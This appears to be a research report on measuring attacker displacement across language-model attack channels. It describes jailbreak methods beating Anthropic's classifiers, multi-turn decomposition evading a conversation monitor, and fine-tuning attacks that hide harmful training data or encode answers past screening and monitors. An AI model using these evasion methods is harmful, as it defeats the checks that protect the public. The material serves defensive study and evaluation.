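After release, the developer can look for displacement in records of real attacks. It cannot assign these attackers to the old or new version at random, so it has to separate the effect of the fix from whatever else changed in the meantime. The criminologists Bowers and Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) in 2003 for the same problem in policing. It compares a target area, a neighbouring area where crime might move, and a control area that reflects the general trend:

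WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, neighbouring and control areas. The subscript 0 means before the intervention and 1 means during or after it. The denominator is negative if the target area improved relative to the control area, and the numerator is negative if the neighbouring area did.

For a language model, the target is the hardened channel and the neighbour is a substitutable one. The control should share the general trend, but the fix must not affect it and displaced attackers must have no reason to go there. If the developer adds a chat safeguard that only covers software exploits, the control could be attempts to get scam messages through chat. Suppose the developer counts these successful attacks in the month before the change and the month after:

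| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target (A): exploits through chat | 200 | 60 |
| Substitute (B): exploits through fine-tuning | 50 | 120 |
| Control (C): scam messages through chat | 100 | 120 |

The numerator is 120/120 − 50/100 = 0.5, and the denominator is 60/120 − 200/100 = −1.5. The quotient is −0.33, so displacement cancelled about a third of the improvement. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a value below −1 means displacement outweighed the improvement, and a positive value indicates diffusion of benefits.

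Without the control, the answer would have been a half, since chat attacks fell by 140 and fine-tuning attacks rose by 70. But scam attacks rose by 20%, so the developer should have expected 60 fine-tuning attacks, and only the other 60 were extra. It should also have expected 240 chat attacks, so it prevented 180. Subtracting the 60 extra fine-tuning attacks leaves 120 attacks prevented overall. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* calls this the total net effect, which is often easier to interpret than the quotient.

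Neither number measures how much of the change could be due to chance. If attacks occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the 60 extra fine-tuning attacks is roughly 29 to 91. If every count were a tenth as large, the quotient would still be −0.33, but the interval for the 6 extra attacks would be about −4 to 16, which is consistent with no displacement. Real intervals are wider because one person often makes many attacks, so the attacks aren't independent.

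The quotient is meaningless if the target did not improve. In Camden, violent crime rose 7.7% in the patrolled area during the operation and 6.6% in the rest of the city, so the denominator was almost zero. Violent crime in the neighbouring area fell by more than half, yet the quotient was −108.5, which would normally mean extreme displacement. For vehicle crime, the patrolled and neighbouring areas both did worse than the rest of the city, so the numerator and denominator were both positive and the quotient was 2.3. Ratcliffe and Breen interpret this as diffusion of benefits, although Bowers and Johnson had warned against looking for either effect when the target did not improve. A developer should check the denominator first, and report the numerator and denominator along with the quotient.

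Changes in detection can distort the counts too. Recorded drug crime in Camden's patrolled area rose 81% during the operation, which Ratcliffe and Breen attribute to the increased police presence detecting more of it. If a developer hardens chat and starts monitoring fine-tuning more closely at the same time, recorded fine-tuning attacks will probably rise even if no attackers have switched from chat.

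The quotient also cannot show that the same people moved. The extra fine-tuning attacks might come from newcomers who read about a new method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests checking whether offenders from the protected area appear in arrest reports elsewhere. A developer could similarly check whether the same attackers appear in more than one channel.

The quotient has a more basic limitation in a red-team test, because criminals choose where to offend, while testers are usually told which channel to attack. Suppose that, on each version, 50 testers attack chat and another 50 attack fine-tuning. Successes through chat fall from 30 to 6, while successes through fine-tuning stay at 20. If the control is also unchanged, the quotient is zero, which normally means no displacement. But nobody in this test could switch channels, so the zero shows only that the chat fix left fine-tuning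 as easy to attack as before. In the free-choice test above, with the same fall in chat successes, half of the improvement disappeared.

A nonzero quotient from assigned testers does not show displacement either. The fix may also have strengthened or weakened the other channel, for example through a shared classifier. In a red-team test, a quotient measures movement only if its counts come from the free-choice group.

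### Errors that create or hide displacement

A fixed list of old attacks exaggerates the improvement on the repaired channel, and it can miss attackers moving to a substitute channel because it contains none of the methods they would try next. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that reduced a fixed attack's success rate to near zero still failed in about a third of episodes against attackers who adapted. A sign of this problem is a success rate that is close to zero on the fixed list but jumps as soon as a person or an adaptive program takes over the attack.

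Part of such a jump may come from the choice of test cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. Against some defences, fixed attacks had low success rates but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The fixed rates came from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from 40 cases known to be vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on the full set was too expensive. The difference between the two rates therefore does not measure the effect of adaptation alone. Success in 20 of the 40 cases would be less than 5% of the full set if the defence held in all the others. The true figure is probably higher, since the adaptive attacks were not run on the rest.

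Another error is to compare models on prompts selected because they worked on the old one. Suppose two equally strong models each fail on any prompt in 30% of tries, at random. If a tester runs a large set of prompts on the old model and keeps those that worked, the old model's recorded failure rate on the kept prompts is 100%, while the new model's is 30%, although neither is safer. Rerunning the kept prompts on the old model would bring its rate back to 30%. In practice a rerun removes only part of the bias, because attackers tune prompts to the weaknesses of a particular model.

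OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set for Astra was written to beat earlier models, so it is biased against them. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data, which tests whether Astra's gains extend beyond its training examples but does not remove this bias. If a tester used such a set for chat and newly written attacks for fine-tuning, chat defenses would seem to improve dramatically while fine-tuning defenses stayed weak. A fairer test would give attackers equal time to develop prompts against each version.

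Unequal budgets alone can produce large differences in success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The study scored the first method on the best of 392 responses to each prompt and the second on a single response. With 392 chances, even a prompt that works 1% of the time would almost always count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a Llama 2 model harmful requests with no jailbreak. When they turned up the model's randomness and sampled 50 responses to each, they succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study, which used a slightly different grader, reached 88% on that model.

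Testers make the same error in a displacement test when they spend a day on the repaired channel and a week on a newly investigated one. The weakness then seems to have moved to the channel they tested longest. Ulurmak and Kurban advise choosing the budgets in advance and reporting success at each one. They also warn against converting single-attempt rates into multi-attempt rates without evidence, because twenty near-identical prompts are not independent attempts.

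A changed grader can create an improvement where there was none. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers should not directly compare new scores with those in earlier system cards. Keeping the same grader is not always enough. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be:

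measured rate = t·α + f·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if t is 90% and f is 30% for the first system, and t is 76% and f is 16% for the second. A fine-tuned model may write in a different style from the original, so the same grader could easily make different errors on the two channels.

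Testers can correct for this by having people check a sample of answers from each channel and version to estimate t and f. They can then calculate the true rate as (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f), which gives 50% for both systems in the example. When few attacks succeed, people can check every success, as Nasr and colleagues did to make sure their attacks had not simply exploited flaws in the scoring.

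The last common error is to count success per attempt on one channel and per goal on another. Suppose testers make 20 attempts at each of 10 goals, and one attempt works for each goal. The success rate is 5% per attempt and 100% per goal. If a report used the first figure for chat and the second for fine-tuning, attacks through fine-tuning would appear to succeed twenty times as often, even though the results were identical. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success rate are often ambiguous, and that later researchers usually cannot correct the problem without very detailed records. Testers should therefore log every attempt with its attacker, goal, channel, system version, cost and full transcript, so that someone else can regrade the answers and calculate success per attempt or per goal.

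## Movement from single prompts to long conversations and disguised text

Anthropic has published red-team results for a series of classifier systems and described the kinds of attack that beat the earlier ones. These results are the closest available thing to a before-and-after case of attackers changing methods within chat. They fall well short of the test in the previous section because the testers, questions, rewards and protected models also changed during the series.

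### What the first classifiers stopped

The series begins with Sharma and colleagues' prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Testers submitted 113 reports, nine of which contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

In a survey, the testers described using role-play, encoded text, gradual escalation over several turns and decomposition (splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless). None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. The most successful testers mainly either reworded a question until it sounded harmless or drew out very long answers that earned points from the automated grader through their length. Sharma and colleagues comment that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component",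 which here seemed to be the grading.

A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of a sample of the testers' prompts. The testers had probably changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even this model no longer gave the harmful answer. Trained refusal lowered the rate to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

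Attacking the grader is a kind of displacement, but the grader exists only in the test. A real attacker gains nothing from a long answer that happens to score well, so counting such answers as successes overstates the remaining danger. On the other hand, testers who spent hours on the grader had less time to look for real weaknesses in the classifiers.

### Scattered requests and disguised answers

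In the original design, the output classifier could miss an answer written in code, because such an answer can look harmless on its own. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such a code. Cunningham and colleagues' testers still got past both classifiers by scattering requests through harmless material and having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones.

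Cunningham and colleagues responded with the exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt first and then the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it. Anthropic explains in its summary of the research that a disguised answer is also easier to recognise next to the prompt that set up the disguise.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair, and two later systems reduced this overhead. One was the two-stage cascade described earlier. The final system screens all traffic with an activation probe on the protected model and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. It then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe may also work especially well on disguised text,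 because a model has to decode a request before it can answer, and its activations may show the request's meaning even when the words look harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions and counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model:

| System | Test queries | High-risk weaknesses | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
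|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find. On a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

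The counts for single systems are too small to compare with confidence. Together, the three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If the true rate had not changed since the older pair, chance would produce a result at least this good about one time in 20, so the rate probably fell, although the tests differed in other ways. The older pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics. The higher reward and extra information should have made weaknesses easier to find, but the new questions could have made them easier or harder to find.

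The entry "None in the bounty programme" needs a caveat. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The final system faced about a third as many queries as the cascade, so its clean record in the bounty programme is weak evidence that equally determined experts would fail.

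Published counts of universal jailbreaks for the first generation of classifiers also disagree. Sharma and colleagues' testers found none, Anthropic's summary mentions one from a bounty programme, and Cunningham and colleagues report four. Differences in strictness may explain some of this, since the prototype refused 44% of traffic and the version with four universal jailbreaks refused only 0.073%. Attackers had also found new methods.

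Even so, the series does show displacement of method among testers. The classifiers stopped well-known attacks, and testers got through with disguises they would not have needed against an unprotected model. The series cannot show how many real attackers would make the same switch. Testers were offered money to break one system, so they had little reason to give up early and nothing to gain from trying a rival's model.

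### The price of disguise

A disguise can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first of Cunningham and colleagues' two disguising attacks, and to 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half.

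Later results suggest that this penalty is shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on five science benchmarks, using 28 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a careful attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to reason for as long as possible.

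Much of the difference arises because nineteen of the jailbreaks used some kind of cipher, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks also did more damage, whether or not they used a cipher.

The 7.7% average is a poor guide to what an attacker would lose in practice, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker can only use those that do. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three protected models with 25 harmful biology prompts. The table sets their results beside the two earlier attacks:

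| Attack | Share of normal score lost | Success against classifiers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disguising attack | 56% | Beat the older pair | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Second disguising attack | 34% | Beat the older pair | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Complex ciphers | About a third | 52–92% not blocked | Zhu and colleagues |
| Best conventional prompt injection | 10–14% | 84% not blocked on two of three models | Zhu and colleagues |
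| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Under 5% | 92–100% not blocked | Zhu and colleagues |

The losses in the first two rows come from GPQA Diamond alone. Jailbreaks caused larger losses there than on Zhu and colleagues' other benchmarks on average, so the losses would probably be somewhat smaller on the full set.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for text that, when added to a request, gets it past a classifier. The question stays in plain language, so the model has nothing to decode. Zhu and colleagues found no relationship between how well the added text evades the classifier and how much it damages the model's answers. The attacker's main work is the search, and a single run produced 135 usable pieces of text. Anyone who obtained them could skip the search, as with other copied methods. The search probably requires many suspicious queries, so account enforcement may have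 a better chance of stopping it than a classifier that judges each exchange separately.

With only 25 prompts, an observed evasion rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 98%. Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier did not block as an evasion, even if the model refused or gave a useless answer. They also measured the model's loss of ability on harmless questions and assumed that the loss would be the same on harmful ones.

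Jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged across the models, they reduced the normal score by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12% on a biology benchmark that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model carries out a series of actions, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average.

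Small losses in accuracy can also compound over a long task. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row, each independent of the others, and cannot check or repeat any of them. Losing 2% of the model's accuracy at every step would reduce the chance of ten correct answers by 18%, and losing 34% would reduce it by 98%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks making it less capable. Their evidence supports this for single questions to the strongest models. For long tasks, the loss of capability may still discourage attackers from switching, but a developer would have to measure it for the particular model, attack and task.

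### Splitting a request over several turns

An attacker can disguise a request within a single message or use decomposition to spread it over a conversation, asking a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers together provide what the attacker wants. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested both single prompts and conversations in an August 2026 audit of six published defences on six open-weight models. The audit used 100 jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources and produced 13,800 records, 6,000 of them from four-turn conversations.

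Five of the defences were for single prompts, and they did little. With no defence, attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. With a defence, the average ranged from 10.7% to 16%. Pratap and colleagues trace this to assumptions that hold for machine-generated attack strings but fail for fluent prose:

- Perplexity filtering looks for text that a language model finds improbable. Strings of near-gibberish stand out, but the detector flagged nothing in 3,000 records of ordinary-sounding jailbreaks.
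- Erase-and-check deletes text from the end of a prompt and tests whether the remainder is openly harmful. Deleting 10%, 30% or 50% gave the same success rate, because the harmful intent ran through the whole prompt.
- Semantic smoothing rewords the prompt several times and takes a vote on the results. The rewording preserved the meaning, and with it the attack.

The other two defences altered characters or masked and refilled words, and neither gave consistent protection. An attacker whose machine-generated strings are blocked by one of these defences could therefore switch to a publicly available plain-language prompt with very little effort. The audit shows that this switch is possible, but it includes no observations of attackers making it.

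The four-turn conversations produced much higher success rates:

| Model | Single prompts, no defence | Four-turn conversations, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 75.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek's failure rate was 75.7 percentage points higher in conversations than on single prompts, but splitting requests across turns may not account for the whole gap. Pratap and colleagues warn that the two absolute rates are not comparable. The tests also differed in size, with each model facing 100 single prompts but 1,000 conversations. To isolate the effect of splitting, a tester would have to pursue the same goals on the same model with both single prompts and conversations.

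DeepSeek's 0% failure rate without erase-and-check may also be unreliable, because the rate was 11% with erase-and-check. That defense can only block prompts, so it should never make a model answer more of them. The most likely explanation is variation between runs or in the grading. Even so, 75.7% is far above any rate DeepSeek showed on single prompts, so testing only single prompts would have badly misrepresented the model.

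The audit's conversation monitor was supposed to catch this kind of attack. It gives each turn a score, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than ordinary conversation and negative otherwise. It then keeps a running total:

total after this turn = max(0, total before + score for this turn)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If every turn looks ordinary, the total stays near zero and the alarm never sounds. The monitor missed 2,220 of the 2,526 successful attacks, or 87.9%. It raised an alarm in the other 12.1%, a lower rate than the 15.1% in conversations where no attack succeeded, so an alarm did not indicate that an attack had worked. Pratap and colleagues call the 15.1% false positives, but many of those conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so the monitor may flag honest users less often than this figure suggests.

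The 87.9% miss rate applies to one version of the monitor. The published design did not specify how to combine the scores, so Pratap and colleagues chose to use a running total. The original designers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual steps looked more suspicious. For half of the 6,000 conversations, the monitor relied on a keyword scorer, which would easily miss a reworded request. The published figure combines these results with those from a language-model scorer.

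The attackers in the audit used prompts already in circulation and did not know which defence they faced, so someone who studied the defences could probably do better. The audit shows uneven protection between single prompts and conversations, which would give a blocked attacker a reason to switch. But no attacker changed method after being blocked, so the audit contains no evidence of displacement.

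### Single-prompt and multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, without its production classifiers, against both a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and attackers who adapt over several turns. On the fixed set, the models refused these shares of the attacks:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
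| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The two older models score low partly because the prompts targeted earlier models, so a refusal rate of 5.8% does not mean GPT-5.6 Sol complies with 94% of the jailbreaks people try on it. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released shortly after Astra, is a fairer comparison because the attackers probably did not write their prompts for it either. Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol is 5 to 17 percentage points, compared with 32 to 92 over GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-6 Sol was trained similarly to Astra, so the smaller lead does not show how much the new generation improved.

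In the multi-turn test, automated attackers probe the model and adapt their approach to its answers. OpenAI allows them a set number of attempts and counts the defence as successful only if every attempt fails. In OpenAI's chart of the results, Astra does better than earlier models. The attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks that Astra learned from.

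Neither test measures displacement, because OpenAI assigned the attackers to a method and none could switch. The results suggest that training made both single-prompt and long-conversation attacks harder, so a blocked attacker would gain less by switching between them. They cannot show which type of attack is now easier, because the tests used different attackers and scoring.

OpenAI's red-teaming of Astra with its safeguards in place comes closer to displacement of method. Known cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no working exploits on the benchmark OpenAI chose. A search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Much of this work relied on access to the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, so outsiders would have a harder time finding the same attacks.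 The search shows that other methods remained after the known ones stopped working, but it doesn't show how many real attackers would find them.

Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which include both what a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model. If the trend Zhu and colleagues found holds for OpenAI's models, a jailbreak that leaves Astra too weak to be useful may weaken its successor much less, so testers would need to rate old jailbreaks again for each new model.

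## Movement to fine-tuning services

Attackers who rely on prompts have to work with the model as the developer trained it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An attacker whose prompts keep failing can therefore try to remove the model's refusals through fine-tuning, then send harmful requests to the altered model.

### How fine-tuning works and which safeguards survive it

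Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the usual process. A customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, and the service adjusts a small part of the model to fit them. The customer then deploys the result and uses it like any other model. Training takes from minutes to hours. Honest customers fine-tune to train on more examples than would fit in a prompt, and to shorten their prompts, which makes each request cheaper and faster.

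Microsoft requires at least ten examples for fine-tuning and warns that so few will hardly change the model's answers. Removing refusals can take much less training than teaching a new task, probably because the model can already produce harmful answers and the training only has to stop it from refusing. A policy brief from Stanford University's HAI research institute describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for under $0.20, compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

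Fine-tuning affects each safeguard layer differently:

| Safeguard layer | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Training can weaken or remove it |
| Activation probe | It remains, but the activations it reads may change |
| Input and output classifiers | Training leaves them intact, if the host runs them on tuned models |
| Account enforcement | It remains, and can also cover training jobs |
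| Customer vetting | The provider can add it before giving access |
| Screening of training data | The provider can add it before training |
| Test of the tuned model | The provider can add it before deployment |

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful in those same categories. The categories do not include cyberattacks, so it is unclear how well either check would catch someone seeking software exploits. Microsoft names the categories that failed and does not charge for a rejected job, which is fair to honest customers but also gives attackers free feedback.

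### The jailbreak-tuning study

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak, then used that jailbreak on them. They targeted five OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions), three of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which they reached through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI and Bedrock screened training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not. To get past the screening, Murphy and colleagues hid a small share of harmful examples among harmless ones.

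Another model graded each tuned model's responses to 60 prohibited requests on a scale from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on harmful examples alone. Adding an innocent-looking style instruction to the same examples raised the score to 0.7 or more. The strongest attacks used jailbreaks that put the model's helpfulness in conflict with its refusals, and they scored close to 1 on every model in the main comparison.

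Several well-known prompt-only jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Murphy and colleagues ran each jailbreak only once per request, although some were designed for repeated attempts, so the comparison somewhat understates what prompts can do.

Partial results on GPT-4 show how refusals and harmfulness changed with the type of training data. Harmful examples made up an even smaller share of the data here:

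| Addition to the harmful examples | Requests refused | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| Trigger phrase | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| Cipher | 52.9% | 0.20 |
| Jailbreak setting helpfulness against refusal | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| Neutral style instruction | 39.2% | 0.46 |

The cipher and the helpfulness jailbreak had almost the same refusal rate, but the cipher's answers were much less specific and convincing. A tester who counted only refusals would have rated the two attacks equally dangerous. The neutral instruction did best here even though it is not a jailbreak on its own, and Murphy and colleagues cannot fully explain why such additions have so much effect.

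Fine-tuning can also avoid most of the loss of ability caused by disguised prompts. On a general knowledge test, three of four OpenAI models scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored lower after every type of fine-tuning. The harmfulness grader did not check whether answers were correct, so the study does not show how much the tuned models would help with a real attack.

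A training job on the commercial services cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. For GPT-4.1, Murphy and colleagues needed ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in total. They already knew the method, so these figures are close to what someone copying it would need.

Jailbreaks that scored higher as prompts also tended to score higher when Murphy and colleagues trained a model on them. An attacker could therefore compare jailbreaks cheaply in chat before paying for a training job, and a developer could use the same comparison to decide which fine-tuning attacks to defend against first. The evidence is limited because few of the jailbreaks worked well as prompts alone.

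This relationship compares jailbreaks with one another, so it does not mean that a model that resists prompts will also resist fine-tuning. Most of the jailbreaks had little effect on the original models, yet the strongest type produced nearly maximal scores after training. Murphy and colleagues call the unsafe version of a fine-tunable model its "evil twin" and urge companies to assume that releasing the model also releases the twin. That description is reasonable for the models and safeguards they tested. They did not study whether attackers blocked in chat turn to fine-tuning.

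### Why screening examples one by one falls short

A provider might respond by screening training data more strictly. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed a way around such screening on GPT-4 in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*. When they submitted harmful examples openly, OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of the data and rejected the job. They then used harmless text to teach the model a private code and trained it on harmful examples written in that code, and the filter accepted the data.

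The tuned model complied with 99.4% of 520 harmful requests when they were encoded and refused all of them in plain English. An unmodified GPT-4, acting as an output classifier, flagged only 4.2% of the encoded answers. The attack required a model that could learn the code, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, so more capable models may be more exposed.

Coded text looks strange, so a provider could reject any text its filter cannot decode. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks that avoid this weakness. They exploit the fact that providers let customers send harmful text for legitimate purposes, such as asking whether a forum post breaks the rules, and that a model can word its answer in several ordinary ways. An attacker can train the model so that its choice of wording secretly signals the answer to a harmful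 question. Each training example looks like one an honest customer might submit, so a filter that checks examples one at a time must either accept the attack or block honest customers too.

Davies and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 61 multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives. They compared their two attacks with two by Halawi and colleagues, and added monitors that checked each exchange for policy violations and suspicious behaviour:

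| Attack | Correct answers without monitors | Correct and not blocked with both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues, first attack | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Davies and colleagues, second attack | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Halawi and colleagues, hidden message in ordinary words | 90.2% | 34.4% |
| Halawi and colleagues, letter cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% |

Even a ban on harmful text in training data would not have stopped the first attack. In another version of it, Davies and colleagues trained the model only on everyday questions, and the model still answered 96.7% of the explosives questions correctly, along with 69.2% of the questions about stealing copyrighted material.

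These results show that screening examples individually cannot reliably stop fine-tuning attacks, but the attack is awkward to use. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so extracting a page of instructions this way would probably take thousands of exchanges. Davies and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build longer answers piece by piece, but they did not test this, and they doubt that theirs is the most practical attack.

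A monitor that examines many exchanges together might detect the pattern. Davies and colleagues made the pattern harder to detect by using up to nine different wordings to signal each answer. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, learned these wordings with little loss of accuracy. Monitoring many exchanges together also costs more and can raise more false alarms.

A provider could also ban harmful text from every request to a tuned model, so that the first of the two starting facts no longer holds. The ban would stop the attack if the provider could enforce it, but customers could no longer use tuned models to moderate forums or classify abuse.

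### Testing the tuned model and checking its answers

When training data looks innocent, a provider can still test the trained model. Fixed safety tests should catch careless attackers. When Halawi and colleagues left refusals out of the training data, their model complied with 7.7% of harmful requests in plain English, which a provider might have noticed. With the refusals included, the rate fell to zero, so the model would have passed such tests.

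The tuned model can also assess its own coded answers, since it can decode them. When Halawi and colleagues asked their model to do this, it labelled 99.2% of its answers as harmful. However, an attacker could train the model to give false assessments, so a provider could not rely on this check alone.

Stronger monitors can detect attacks that earlier ones missed. GPT-4 could not decode either of Halawi and colleagues' encoding schemes even with 25 examples, but Davies and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode text from both. A provider that keeps its customers' training data could therefore screen it again whenever a stronger monitor becomes available.

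Another defense is to run classifiers separately from the tuned model, so that the customer's training cannot change them. They should work best against jailbreak-tuning that produces plain-language answers. They are much weaker against private codes, and in Davies and colleagues' attacks the request and the reply both appear harmless, so even an exchange classifier would have nothing harmful to detect.

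Good classifiers can still make attackers worse off by displacing them from open fine-tuning methods to less effective covert ones. The GPT-4 model that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned performed only about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test of commonsense reasoning when it used encoded text. In a direct comparison on GPT-4, Murphy and colleagues' jailbreak-tuning produced a significantly more harmful model than either of Halawi and colleagues' attacks.

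Developers have also tried to make refusals survive changes to the weights, but according to Murphy and colleagues, no method for doing this had proved robust by 2025.

### Who can fine-tune what in 2026

The largest providers now offer fine-tuning mainly on older models, or limit who can use it on newer ones:

| Service | Models open to fine-tuning | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models, such as GPT-4.1 | Existing active customers only, with no new jobs after 6 January 2027 |
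| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and some open-weight models | Customers with the required permissions |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning only | By invitation |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, with reinforcement fine-tuning in preview | Customers report needing approval for Gemini 3.1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Mainly Amazon's own Nova models | AWS customers |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out a gradual closure of its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so it may be unrelated to safety.

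Amazon Bedrock was once the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Claude 3 Haiku entered its final phase in the main regions on 10 March 2026, which ended new fine-tuning jobs there. AWS scheduled the model's removal from the last regions for 27 November. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several Nova models as alternatives.

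A Google customer requesting access in the forum post *Allowlist request* reported that only Gemini 2.5 models appeared as options for supervised fine-tuning. In autumn 2026, Google Cloud announced a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning through its web console in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that Google did not screen training data, but a tester would need to check whether this is still true.

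The newest OpenAI model in Microsoft's May 2026 list was GPT-5, which is about a year older than GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes how customers train it. The model generates answers and learns from the scores that a grader gives them, rather than copying example answers. Customers can write the grader themselves, so a provider would have to screen it as well as the training prompts.

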